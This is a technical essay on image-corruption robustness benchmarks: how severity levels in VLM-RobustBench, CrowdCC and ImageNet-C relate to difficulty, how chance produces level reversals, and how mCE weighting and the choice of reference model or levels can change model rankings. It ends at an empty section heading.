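Readers of graded results usually assume that a model does worse at a higher level of the same corruption, for example at level 4 than at level 3. They also assume that a given level is about equally hard for every corruption, so level 3 of fog is about as hard as level 3 of noise. The second assumption already failed for smoke and dust, which differed in difficulty at equal contrast. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow a broader test.

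### Vision-language models at three levels

VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues published in March 2026, tests 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The models come from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). The benchmark has 42 corruptions at low, middle and high levels and seven without levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly. The paper separately reports results for the other two, which reason at length before answering.

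The questions are multiple choice and come from two existing tests. The sample from MMBench has 869 questions, mostly about what a picture shows, and the nine models get 85 to 91% of them right on clean pictures. The sample from MMMU-Pro has 532 specialist questions with up to ten options, and the models get 31 to 42% right. Removing the picture lowers accuracy by an average of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so corruption has much less room to lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

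The table gives the average loss of accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL low | middle | high | InternVL3.5 low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the picture) | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 7.94 | 26.30 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 4.65 | 10.94 | 1.60 | 7.23 | 13.36 |
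| Solarising (inverting bright pixels) | 5.47 | 5.00 | 9.03 | 6.88 | 6.68 | 12.93 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 2.19 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 5.98 | 12.39 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |

Corruptions at the same level differ widely in difficulty. At the high level, upsampling lowers the Qwen3-VL models' scores by almost 29 points, while JPEG compression lowers them by 0.3. The largest single loss is 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under high-level upsampling. Differences between corruptions can also outweigh differences between levels. Averaged over the nine models, low-level glass blur lowers scores by 8.1 points and high-level darkening by only 1.6, although the darkened picture looks far worse.

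The darkening figure is less certain because a breakdown in the same paper gives a loss of 3.99 points for the Qwen3-VL models alone. That breakdown is probably wrong, since only about 3.1% of those models' answers went from right to wrong under strong darkening, and accuracy cannot fall by more than that. Low glass blur lowers accuracy more than strong darkening does with either figure.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty and that current models are much more sensitive to spatial changes than to noise, compression or changes in brightness. In the conference version, prepared for ICML 2026, they extend the test to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and keep the claim about severity.

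The claim depends on what "severity" means. The paper reports no human ratings or image quality scores, so the only measure of severity is the label the designers gave each setting. Those labels are not comparable even between two types of noise. Gaussian noise at the high level has a standard deviation of 0.10. Shot noise at the low level has a parameter of 25. If this parameter is defined as in ImageNet-C, the setting matches level 2 there and has a standard deviation of 0.14 at mid-grey, so "low" shot noise would be stronger than "high" Gaussian noise.

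The high settings for noise and compression are also mild compared with those in the older ImageNet-C benchmark. The Gaussian noise level of 0.10 and the JPEG quality of 20 both fall between ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2. The finding that models cope well with these corruptions may not hold at harsher settings.

Some of the losses on spatial corruptions may not reflect the model's perception. Enlarging a picture removes nothing by itself. Saxena and colleagues attribute the losses to interpolation artefacts, but a later step, such as cropping the enlarged picture back to its original size, could matter more. If the width and height had each been enlarged sixfold, that crop would leave 1/36 of the scene.

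A left-right flip lowers MMBench scores by an average of 6.9 points, but it also changes the correct answer to any question about left and right, and the benchmark keeps the original answers.

### Why glass blur gets easier

Glass blur is the clearest exception to the order of levels. It lowers Gemma 3's score by 10.7 points at the low level but by only 5.5 at the high level. For the two Molmo2 models, the loss shrinks from about 6.9 points to 6.1. It also shrinks for the two families in the table, so all four families show the reversal. Saxena and colleagues treat this as evidence that how severe a corruption looks to a person does not always match how hard it is for a model.

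A simpler explanation is that the random movement of pixels in VLM-RobustBench's glass blur is probably the same at every level. Its schedule lists only the width of the blur, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 pixels. ImageNet-C's glass blur changes both the blurring and the movement from level to level.

If so, the wider blur may be hiding the damage that the movement does. A wider blur before the shuffling makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so swapping them changes less. A wider second blur, after the shuffling, smooths away more of the grain that it leaves behind. The effect of the second blur is easy to estimate by treating that grain as independent from pixel to pixel. The share of its standard deviation that survives a blur with kernel weights w is

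$$\sqrt{\sum_{u,v} w(u,v)^2}$$

which comes to 64% at the low level, 31% at the middle level and 22% at the high level. Two-thirds of the remaining grain disappears between "low" and "high".

Other results from the benchmark confirm that the blurring itself does little harm. Plain Gaussian blur at the low level has the same width as low glass blur, 0.5 pixels, but is not among the five most harmful low-level corruptions for any of the nine models. Molmo2-8B loses 0.6 points to the fifth corruption on its list, so it loses at most 0.6 to Gaussian blur. It loses 6.3 to low glass blur, and nearly all of that loss must come from moving the pixels.

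The reversal therefore probably comes from how the designers set the levels. Raising the level increases the blur, which is harmless and hides the harmful scrambling of pixels. The models themselves are surprisingly sensitive to scrambled pixels. Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because these models cut a picture into small patches, and scrambling makes the patches unlike those seen in training. A direct test of this explanation would hold the blur at 0.5 pixels and raise only the distance that pixels move. If accuracy then fell steadily, the levels would be in the expected order again. If the existing code already increases the movement with the level, this explanation fails and the reversal becomes much harder to account for.

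### How chance produces reversals

To measure how common reversals are across all 42 corruptions, not just glass blur, Saxena and colleagues compared each model's losses at the three levels of each corruption. They recorded a violation whenever the loss was larger at one level than at the next level up. They also calculated the rank correlation, ρ, between level and loss, which is 1 when the loss rises at each higher level.

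| Test | Violation rate | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

These rates match 114 and 212 violations among 378 curves (nine models times 42 corruptions). The paper's two definitions of a violation differ on ties. The main text excludes them, while the caption of the results counts any curve on which the loss "does not strictly increase". Ties are likely with so few questions, so the choice of definition could change the rates.

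A strict test like this counts a reversal of one question the same as a reversal of a hundred. One question accounts for 0.12 points on the MMBench sample and 0.19 on the MMMU-Pro sample. Solarising, for example, lowers Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 4.5 points at the low level and 4.1 at the middle level, which counts as a violation even though the difference is three or four questions.

The measured losses depend partly on chance. Saxena and colleagues used 869 of the 4,329 available questions, and a different sample of the same size would have given different losses. Different random seeds would have too, since each random corruption is drawn only once per picture. Saxena and colleagues argue that violations reflect "true model behavior rather than sampling variance" because each picture has a fixed seed, which makes the corruptions deterministic. But fixed seeds only ensure that a second run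 on the same questions gives the same result.

This sampling error can be estimated from how many answers change between the clean and the corrupted picture. The table gives these changes as a share of all answers, averaged over models and corruptions.

| Test | Level | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Low | 1.79 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| MMBench | Middle | 3.37 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
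| MMBench | High | 6.33 | 1.78 | 4.55 |
| MMMU-Pro | Low | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.42 |
| MMMU-Pro | Middle | 3.20 | 2.31 | 0.89 |
| MMMU-Pro | High | 4.47 | 2.82 | 1.65 |

If b is the share of answers that go from right to wrong, g the share that go from wrong to right, and n the number of questions, the standard error of the net loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + g - (b - g)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error at the low level is about 0.6 points on MMBench and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, the average loss grows by only 0.47 points from low to middle, about half the standard error. If the difference between those two levels has a similar standard error, a corruption whose true loss grows by 0.47 points would still show a smaller loss at the middle level about 30% of the time. The loss could also appear to shrink by chance between the middle and high levels.

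The reported figures fit this account. Suppose that a share f of the curves are so flat that their three losses fall in random order, while the other curves are always in the right order. Three values in random order are correctly sorted one time in six and have an average ρ of zero. Ignoring ties, the violation rate would be 5f/6 and the mean ρ would be 1 − f. MMMU-Pro's violation rate of 56.1% then implies that f is 0.67 and the mean ρ is 0.33, close to the 0.34 that Saxena and colleagues report. For MMBench, the same calculation gives a mean ρ of 0.64, but the reported value is 0.71, so its violations are somewhat milder than random ordering would produce.

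Many curves are almost flat. Even at the high level, half of the 378 combinations of model and corruption lose one point or less on MMMU-Pro, and a quarter of them do on MMBench.

Other mixtures could produce the same numbers, and chance doesn't explain the glass blur reversal, which is large and appears in every family. But the violation rates are weak evidence that levels are generally out of order. Much of the difference between 30% and 56% probably comes from MMMU-Pro's smaller sample and smaller losses. Running both tests in full would cut the standard error by more than half. Counting only reversals larger than that error would then distinguish schedules that fail to order the levels by difficulty from those whose curves are flat.

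### Crowd counting at three levels

Averaging over many models and pictures removes most of the chance reversals. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) did this for models that estimate how many people are in a photograph. It tested 26 models on 2,432 test pictures from four collections, with 23 corruptions at light, moderate and high levels. It also tested versions of the models with reduced numerical precision, but the results below are for full precision.

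Cropping a photograph removes people from it, so a model that counts fewer people may be correct. For the seven corruptions that crop, warp or cover parts of the scene, Hasan and Peng therefore subtracted the heads no longer visible from the reference count and scaled the error to the number of people still visible. Without this correction, a higher level could look harder merely because the correct count had changed.

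They measure relative degradation, the percentage by which a corruption raises a model's average counting error. If a model is off by 10 people on average on clean pictures and 15 on corrupted ones, its relative degradation is 50%.

On this measure, all 23 corruptions get harder at each step when the results are averaged over models and collections. Hasan and Peng note that the order need not hold for every picture or every model, so their result doesn't contradict Saxena and colleagues, who tested each model separately. The result is still good evidence that a carefully built schedule can put levels in the right order on average. In VLM-RobustBench, the levels of glass blur are not in the right order even on average.

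The corruptions get harder at very different rates. Degradation from far-field defocus, which blurs the distant part of a scene, rises from 17.71% at the light level to 181.89% at the high level. The average over the three levels is 98.75%, so the moderate level must be about 97%. The blur width grows in equal steps (5, 10 and 15% of the typical distance between heads), and the degradation grows in nearly equal steps of 79 and 85 points. Several other corruptions change much less from level to level. Cast shadow is the mildest, with an average of 11.50% over all levels. These two averages differ about ninefold, which supports Hasan and Peng's explicit statement that their levels do not equate difficulty across corruptions.

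The steep rise for defocus comes mostly from one collection. Averaged over models and levels, defocus raises the error by 320% on ShanghaiTech B and by 22 to 29% on the other three collections. ShanghaiTech B has fairly sparse street scenes on which the models make small errors without defocus, so even a moderate absolute increase is a large percentage. CSRNet, one of the older models, is a clear example.

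| Collection | Clean error (people) | Error under defocus | Increase | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 67.4 | 86.3 | 18.9 | 28% |
| ShanghaiTech B | 11.4 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 340% |
| UCF-QNRF | 95.8 | 126.1 | 30.3 | 32% |
| JHU-Crowd++ | 68.9 | 88.7 | 19.8 | 29% |

CSRNet miscounts by 39 more people on ShanghaiTech B and by 30 more on UCF-QNRF. These increases are fairly close in people, but the percentage increase is more than ten times as large on ShanghaiTech B. Without that dataset, far-field defocus would drop from the hardest of the 23 corruptions to about the eighth hardest, and Gaussian noise would be the hardest. Whether one corruption is harder than another therefore depends on the pictures and on whether the measure is absolute or relative.

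### Right answers that turn wrong, and wrong ones that turn right

An accuracy curve shows only the difference between the number of correct answers a model loses and the number it gains when pictures are corrupted. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the losses and gains separately in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruptions at five levels, and sorted every answer by whether it was right on the clean picture and whether it was right on the corrupted one.

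| On the clean picture | On the corrupted picture | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.91% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.04% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.82% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.23% |

Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but almost 17% of the answers changed between right and wrong, with 12.04% becoming wrong and 4.82% becoming right. These shares would be smaller on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues chose the 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, partly for how much corruption changed the answers of three small models.

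How far accuracy falls also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Corruption turned 23.18% of the originally right answers wrong and 10.03% of the originally wrong answers right. A model with clean accuracy a would then change by

$$0.1003\,(1 - a) - 0.2318\,a$$

which is zero when a is about 0.30. At those rates, a model that gets fewer than 30% of clean pictures right would become more accurate under corruption, simply because it has more wrong answers that can change than right ones. The rates differ between models and sets of questions, so 30% is only a rough guide. But the models in VLM-RobustBench start at 31 to 42% on MMMU-Pro, not far above it, and this helps explain why their accuracy there falls so little.

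One of them, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored higher on corrupted pictures than on clean ones in 74.4% of the 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues think this confirms that the model barely uses the pictures on that test. Luck could also contribute, because every setting is compared with the same clean run. If the model happened to miss five questions in that run that it usually gets right when the picture is slightly changed, most settings would appear to gain almost a point.

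Gains of this kind become more common as the corruption gets stronger. In VLM-RobustBench, the share of answers that go from wrong to right rises with every level on both tests, as the earlier table shows. Sui and colleagues found a similar pattern with a score that also accounts for the models' confidence. At higher levels, the score worsened for answers that were originally right and improved for those that were originally wrong. They see this as instability, since a severe corruption can change a wrong answer to the right one without giving the model any better evidence. On a multiple-choice test, some changed answers will be right by chance.

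Sui and colleagues also followed each question through all five levels, which gave 209,703 sequences of answers. Some right answers turned wrong at one level and stayed wrong, while others became right again at a higher level. Some wrong answers became right and then wrong again. A model can therefore fail a question at one level and answer it correctly at a higher one, even when its average accuracy falls as the level rises.

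Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in confidence. Among the answers that stayed right, the probability the models gave to the chosen option fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points, a small drop that an accuracy curve would not show.

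## How the levels are combined into one score

Testing a model on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each of 15 corruption types at each of five severity levels. Papers usually combine them into one number, and the standard one is the mean corruption error (mCE). The mCE gives errors under some corruptions more weight than equal errors under others, so it can rank models differently than another reasonable average would.

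### Corruption error and its mean

Let E with subscripts s and c be the share of pictures that a model gets wrong at level s of corruption c. To get the corruption error (CE), Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the five error rates and divide by the same sum for a reference model, AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

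A CE of 100% means that the model makes as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions.

The table lists the published values for ResNet-50. Multiplying its CE by AlexNet's mean error gives ResNet-50's mean error over the five levels. The last column shows how much the CE changes when a model's mean error changes by 10 percentage points.

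| Corruption | AlexNet's mean error (%) | ResNet-50's CE (%) | ResNet-50's mean error, calculated (%) | CE points per 10 points of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 | 11.3 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 | 11.2 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 | 10.8 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 | 12.2 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 | 12.7 |
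| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.8 | 12.5 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 | 11.5 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 | 12.1 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 | 12.2 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 | 17.7 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 | 11.7 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 15.5 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 | 13.9 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 16.5 |

The 15 CE values average 76.9%, while the reported mCE is 76.7%. Rounding to whole numbers can shift the average by up to half a point, so the two figures are consistent.

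### The hidden weights

Writing the mCE as one sum over all 75 error rates shows how much each of them counts:

$$\text{mCE} = \sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \frac{E_{s,c}}{75\,A_c}$$

Here A is AlexNet's mean error on the corruption. It doesn't depend on the level, so within one corruption a percentage point of error counts the same at level 1 as at level 5. Across corruptions, a point counts for more where AlexNet makes fewer errors. If AlexNet's mean error is 90%, lowering a model's mean error by 10 points lowers its CE by 11.1 points. If AlexNet's is 55%, the same improvement lowers CE by 18.2 points. In the actual benchmark, a point under brightness counts 1.6 times as much as a point under impulse noise.

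These weights are reasonable for comparing proportional improvements. A model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet scores 50 CE points lower under any corruption, whether that means 28 fewer mistakes per 100 pictures (brightness) or 46 fewer (impulse noise). But for estimating how many pictures a model will get wrong, there is no reason to count a mistake on a brightened picture more heavily than one on a noisy picture unless brightened pictures are more common, and AlexNet's error rate doesn't measure that.

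The levels are weighted equally only if the errors are added up before dividing by the reference model's errors. Suppose the reference model gets 50% wrong at level 1 and 100% at level 5. Dividing at each level and then averaging the ratios would make a percentage point of error at level 1 count twice as much as one at level 5. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for recognising handwritten Tamil characters, makes clear which method it uses by specifying the "ratio-of-sums definition".

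A combined score also needs a rule for corruptions without levels. For each of the seven in VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues use a single error rate, while for each of the other 42 they sum the error rates over three levels. They average all 49 equally, so, leaving aside the reference model's weights, an error on an image turned upside down counts three times as much as an error at one level of blur.

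### Why the choice of reference matters

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking of models, although any baseline gives a usable score. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets everything wrong.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error on corruption A | 40% | 55% |
| Error on corruption B | 80% | 62% |
| mCE if the reference errs on 50% of A and 100% of B | 80% | 86% |
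| mCE if the reference errs on 100% of both | 60% | 58.5% |

X has the lower mCE with the first reference because its 15-point lead on A counts double. With the second reference, the mCE is the average error, which is lower for Y.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which trains networks to predict the mCE of other networks, uses a ResNet18 as its reference and notes that normalising doesn't change the order of models on any individual corruption. That is correct, but normalising can change their order on the average over corruptions.

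The problem is worse with a strong reference model. AlexNet makes many errors under every corruption, so its weights stay within a factor of 1.6 of each other. If the reference network got only 6% of brightened pictures wrong, each percentage point of error under brightness would add almost 17 points to the CE for brightness. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports an example on CIFAR-10-C, with its own baseline network as the reference. One model has an average accuracy of 80.95%, against 77.28% for the baseline. It makes 16% fewer errors overall, but its mCE is 108.25%, worse than the baseline's 100%. This can happen only if the model does relatively badly on the corruptions that the baseline handles best. Two other models in the same comparison have almost the same average accuracy (82.92% and 82.99%) but mCEs of 98.3% and 89.2%.

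Current papers use different reference models, so an mCE means little unless the reference is named. *uTHCD-C* uses VGG16-BN, while *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) leaves the baseline in its formula unspecified. In *uTHCD-C*, a ConvNeXt network has an mCE of 0.75 (75%), which means it makes a quarter fewer errors than VGG16-BN on handwriting. ResNet-50 has a similar mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, but this means about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on photographs.

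### Relative mCE

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is good at clean pictures. To isolate the damage that corruption does, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative CE, which subtracts each model's clean error at every level:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

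The paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think that the clean error is subtracted only once from each sum. The published results show that it is subtracted at every severity level. For JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean pictures to a mean of 46.7%, an increase of 22.8 points. AlexNet's rises by 17.2 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%. The ratio of these increases is 133%, close to the published 132%. Subtracting the clean error only once from each sum would give 81%.

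The relative mCE is the average of the 15 relative CEs. It can differ sharply from the mCE, as in these results from 2019 (all in per cent).

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
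| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mostly because they did better on all pictures, and that robustness itself had barely changed. DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-101 improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 did so despite making more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures.

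The relative mCE weights corruptions more unevenly than the mCE does. AlexNet's error rises by only 13.0 points under brightness but by 48.8 under impulse noise, so each point of added error counts almost four times as much under brightness. A single corruption can therefore strongly affect the score. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative CE of 229% for JPEG, and without that corruption its relative mCE would fall from 118% to about 110%.

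With a plain average of the losses, ResNet-50 still loses more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet (37 points versus 35), so uneven weights don't explain its result. A better objection is that AlexNet has fewer points to lose because its clean accuracy is lower. AlexNet drops from 56.5% to 21.1%, keeping 37% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 drops from 76.1% to about 39%, keeping 51%. By that measure, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust.

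A classifier that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes gets 99.9% of pictures wrong with or without corruption. Its relative mCE is therefore zero, a perfect score, although its mCE is about 129%. Relative mCE is only informative alongside the clean error. In VLM-RobustBench, mCE also ranks models differently from a score that measures each model's loss under corruption relative to what it gains from seeing the picture.

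The mCE or the plain error rate is more relevant for choosing a model to deploy on low-quality images, since a wrong answer does the same harm however the model would have classified a clean image. The relative score is more useful for studying why models fail.

### Levels that every model passes or fails

A severity level helps rank models only if their scores on it differ. It doesn't help if it is so hard that every model fails (a floor effect) or so easy that every model does about as well as on clean images (a ceiling effect).

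Levels at which every model fails still count in the average, and they can affect the final ranking. Suppose model P beats model Q by 10 points at three of the five fog levels, and both get every image wrong at the other two. P's average lead under fog is 6 points. If Q leads by 8 points at every level of blur, Q has the better average over the two corruptions. If the two fog levels that both models fail were left out, P's lead under fog would be 10 points, and P would have the better average.

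At some ImageNet-C levels, some networks get almost no pictures right. At level 5 of the contrast corruption, both of Ford and colleagues' networks classified fewer than 4% of the stored pictures correctly. AlexNet's mean error under impulse noise is 92.3%, so its accuracies at the five levels add up to only 38.5 percentage points, and most of those points probably come from the milder levels. Making level 5 harsher would hardly change AlexNet's total, but it could considerably lower a stronger network's accuracy and so worsen that network's CE.

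Some pictures are impossible for any model to classify, such as a snowy hillside that extra brightness has turned completely white. The best possible mCE is therefore above zero, but nobody knows by how much.

*SwordBench* shows that the mildest levels of noise have little visible effect on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Gaussian noise visibly lowers its accuracy only from level 3, and shot noise only from level 4, so the first two or three levels mostly measure how well CLIP does on ordinary pictures.

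The ceiling can be estimated for the whole benchmark. If corruption did a model no harm at all, its error would equal its clean error at every level, and its mCE would be

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{E_{\text{clean}}}{A_c} \approx 1.29\,E_{\text{clean}}$$

For ResNet-50, this no-harm score is 30.9%, so about 40% of its mCE comes from errors it also makes on clean images. Corruption accounts for the other 45.8 points.

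### Plain average accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard mainly for adversarial robustness, scores models on common corruptions by their average accuracy over all corruption types and levels, without a reference model (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). Each of the 75 settings therefore counts equally. The score equals 100% minus the mCE computed with a reference model that gets everything wrong.

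Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's notes, lists 12 entries for ImageNet-C. AlexNet scores 21.12%, which agrees with the 21.1% implied by its errors in the 2019 paper. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39.48%, close to the 39% calculated above. The best entry, a transformer called DeiT-B with extra robustness training, scores 67.55%.

Plain accuracy is easier to interpret than the mCE, and it doesn't change when researchers pick a new reference. But it hides differences in clean accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered artistic style scores 39.92% on corrupted images, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, although its clean accuracy is 60.08%, compared with 76.72% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy therefore drops 20 points under corruption, while the ordinary network's drops 37.

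Software errors can also change a ranking, even when the scores are plain averages. Until May 2022, RobustBench unnecessarily enlarged the stored ImageNet-C images from 224 to 256 pixels and then cropped them back to 224. Removing that step swapped the top two entries.

Papers can report both scores. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which proposes a training method, gives the unweighted average error and the mCE. If the two scores rank a pair of models differently, readers know that the ranking depends on the weights.

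### ImageNet-C scores since 2019

Early researchers using ImageNet-C tried to improve ResNet-50 without replacing it. On the leaderboard in the project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, mCE falls from 76.7% with ordinary training to 53.6% with a combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. *DINOv3* (2025) reported a much lower mCE of 19.6% for a vision model with 7 billion parameters, trained without human labels, and compared it with other large models under the same procedure.

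The table shows these results beside the older ones. The last two columns use the no-harm score above, which assumes AlexNet as the reference. All values are percentages except those in the last column, which are in mCE points.

| Model | Clean error | mCE | No-harm score | Part due to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 23.9 | 76.7 | 30.9 | 45.8 |
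| Assemble-ResNet50 | 17.9 | 56.5 | 23.2 | 33.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 31.3 | 22.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | 12.1 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| Web-DINO | 14.1 | 31.2 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9 | 30.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| PEcore | 10.7 | 22.7 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 15.0 | 4.6 |

*DINOv3* cites Hendrycks and Dietterich for the metric, which implies all five levels and AlexNet as the reference. Unlike in the 2019 procedure, a linear classifier sits on top of each frozen model, and the images are 448 or 512 pixels wide instead of 224. The models were also trained on very large image collections that probably contain many dark, blurred and compressed photographs, so they may have had more exposure to these corruptions than a network trained only on ImageNet. These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 76.7% to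 19.6%, but they mean that small gaps between the old and new results tell us little.

Two pairs in the table show that models with similar mCE can differ in how much corruption harms them. Assemble-ResNet50 and the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix are 2.9 mCE points apart, but much of Assemble-ResNet50's score comes from its high clean accuracy, and corruption harms it far more. SigLIP 2 has a slightly better mCE than Web-DINO, but corruption harms it more.

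More than three-quarters of DINOv3's mCE would remain if corruption did no harm. If its errors are spread evenly over the corruptions, it gets about 15% of corrupted pictures wrong, compared with 11.6% of clean ones. For the best models, errors that would occur even on clean pictures now contribute more to the mCE than corruption does, so the score leaves little room to measure further progress in robustness. Some of the remaining damage from corruption may come from pictures that nobody could recognise.

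One response is to report only the hardest level. *Later Is Better* (2026), a paper on speeding up vision transformers by processing fewer pieces of each picture, gives accuracy only at level 5 for ImageNet-C-bar and the ImageNet version of 3D Common Corruptions. It uses the 5,000-picture subset from RobustBench. Its method raises average accuracy by 0.65 to 1.45 points on ImageNet-C-bar and by 0.76 to 0.91 points on 3D Common Corruptions. The scores are between 41% and 51%, well above chance and well below 100%. These figures can't be converted into an mCE because the other four levels are missing, and a method that leads at level 5 may not lead at the others.

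## When the ranking of methods depends on the levels tested

Adding, dropping or moving a severity level can change which of two methods ranks higher, but only if each method is more accurate than the other at some corruption strength. This follows from how benchmarks calculate their scores.

### Why crossing curves allow either order

Let a(t) be a model's accuracy on pictures corrupted at strength t. Plotted against t, it gives the model's accuracy curve. A benchmark reads the curve at k strengths and averages the results with positive weights that add up to 1:

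$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, a(t_i)$$

With five equally weighted levels, each weight is 1/5. Leaving out a level gives it a weight of zero, so a designer who chooses levels is choosing weights. The difference between the scores of two methods, A and B, is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\big[a_A(t_i) - a_B(t_i)\big]$$

Suppose A's curve lies above B's everywhere. Then every bracket is positive, and so is the sum. A wins whatever the levels and weights.

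Suppose the accuracy curves of methods A and B cross, so that A is more accurate at strength t′ and B at t″. A benchmark that tests only at t′ ranks A first, and one that tests only at t″ ranks B first. Requiring five different levels doesn't prevent this, because accuracy normally changes gradually with strength. A therefore keeps its lead over a small range around t′, and a designer can fit all five levels into that range.

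The same argument applies to several corruptions at once. On ImageNet-C, one model ranks above another under every weighting only if it does better in all 75 combinations of corruption type and level. The mean corruption error also uses positive weights, so changing the reference model cannot reverse the order of two models if one does better in all 75.

### An invented example

Suppose A and B have these error rates under some blur (in per cent, lower is better).

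| Level | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 35 | A by 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | A by 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 48 | A by 3 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | B by 10 |
| 5 | 95 | 78 | B by 17 |

The curves cross between levels 3 and 4, and the average error depends on which levels the benchmark includes.

| Levels tested | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 53.0 | 52.2 | B |
| 1 to 4 | 42.5 | 45.75 | A |
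| 2 to 4 | 48.3 | 49.3 | A |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 55.0 | 53.7 | B |
| 5 only | 95.0 | 78.0 | B |

B's win over all five levels depends on how much level 5 counts. A leads by an average of 3.25 points over levels 1 to 4, and B leads by 17 points at level 5. If g is A's lead in one set of conditions and h is B's lead in another, the two methods tie when the second set has a weight of

$$\frac{g}{g+h}$$

which is 3.25/20.25, or 16%, in this case. Equal weighting gives level 5 a weight of 20%, just enough for B to win.

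A reader can quickly check whether a published lead depends on level 5. Dropping one of five levels reverses a method's average lead if its lead at that level is more than five times the average. B leads by 0.8 points on average, or 4 points in total over the five levels. It leads by 17 points at level 5, so it trails by 13 points in total over the other four.

In the contrast results of Ford and colleagues, the ranking of two networks depends on whether the fifth level is included. On the stored files, the ordinary network has the higher average accuracy over all five levels (35.9% against 35.8%), but the noise-trained network has the higher average over the first four (44.2% against 44.1%). With margins this small, it would be safer to call the two networks equal.

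### How stable rankings are across levels

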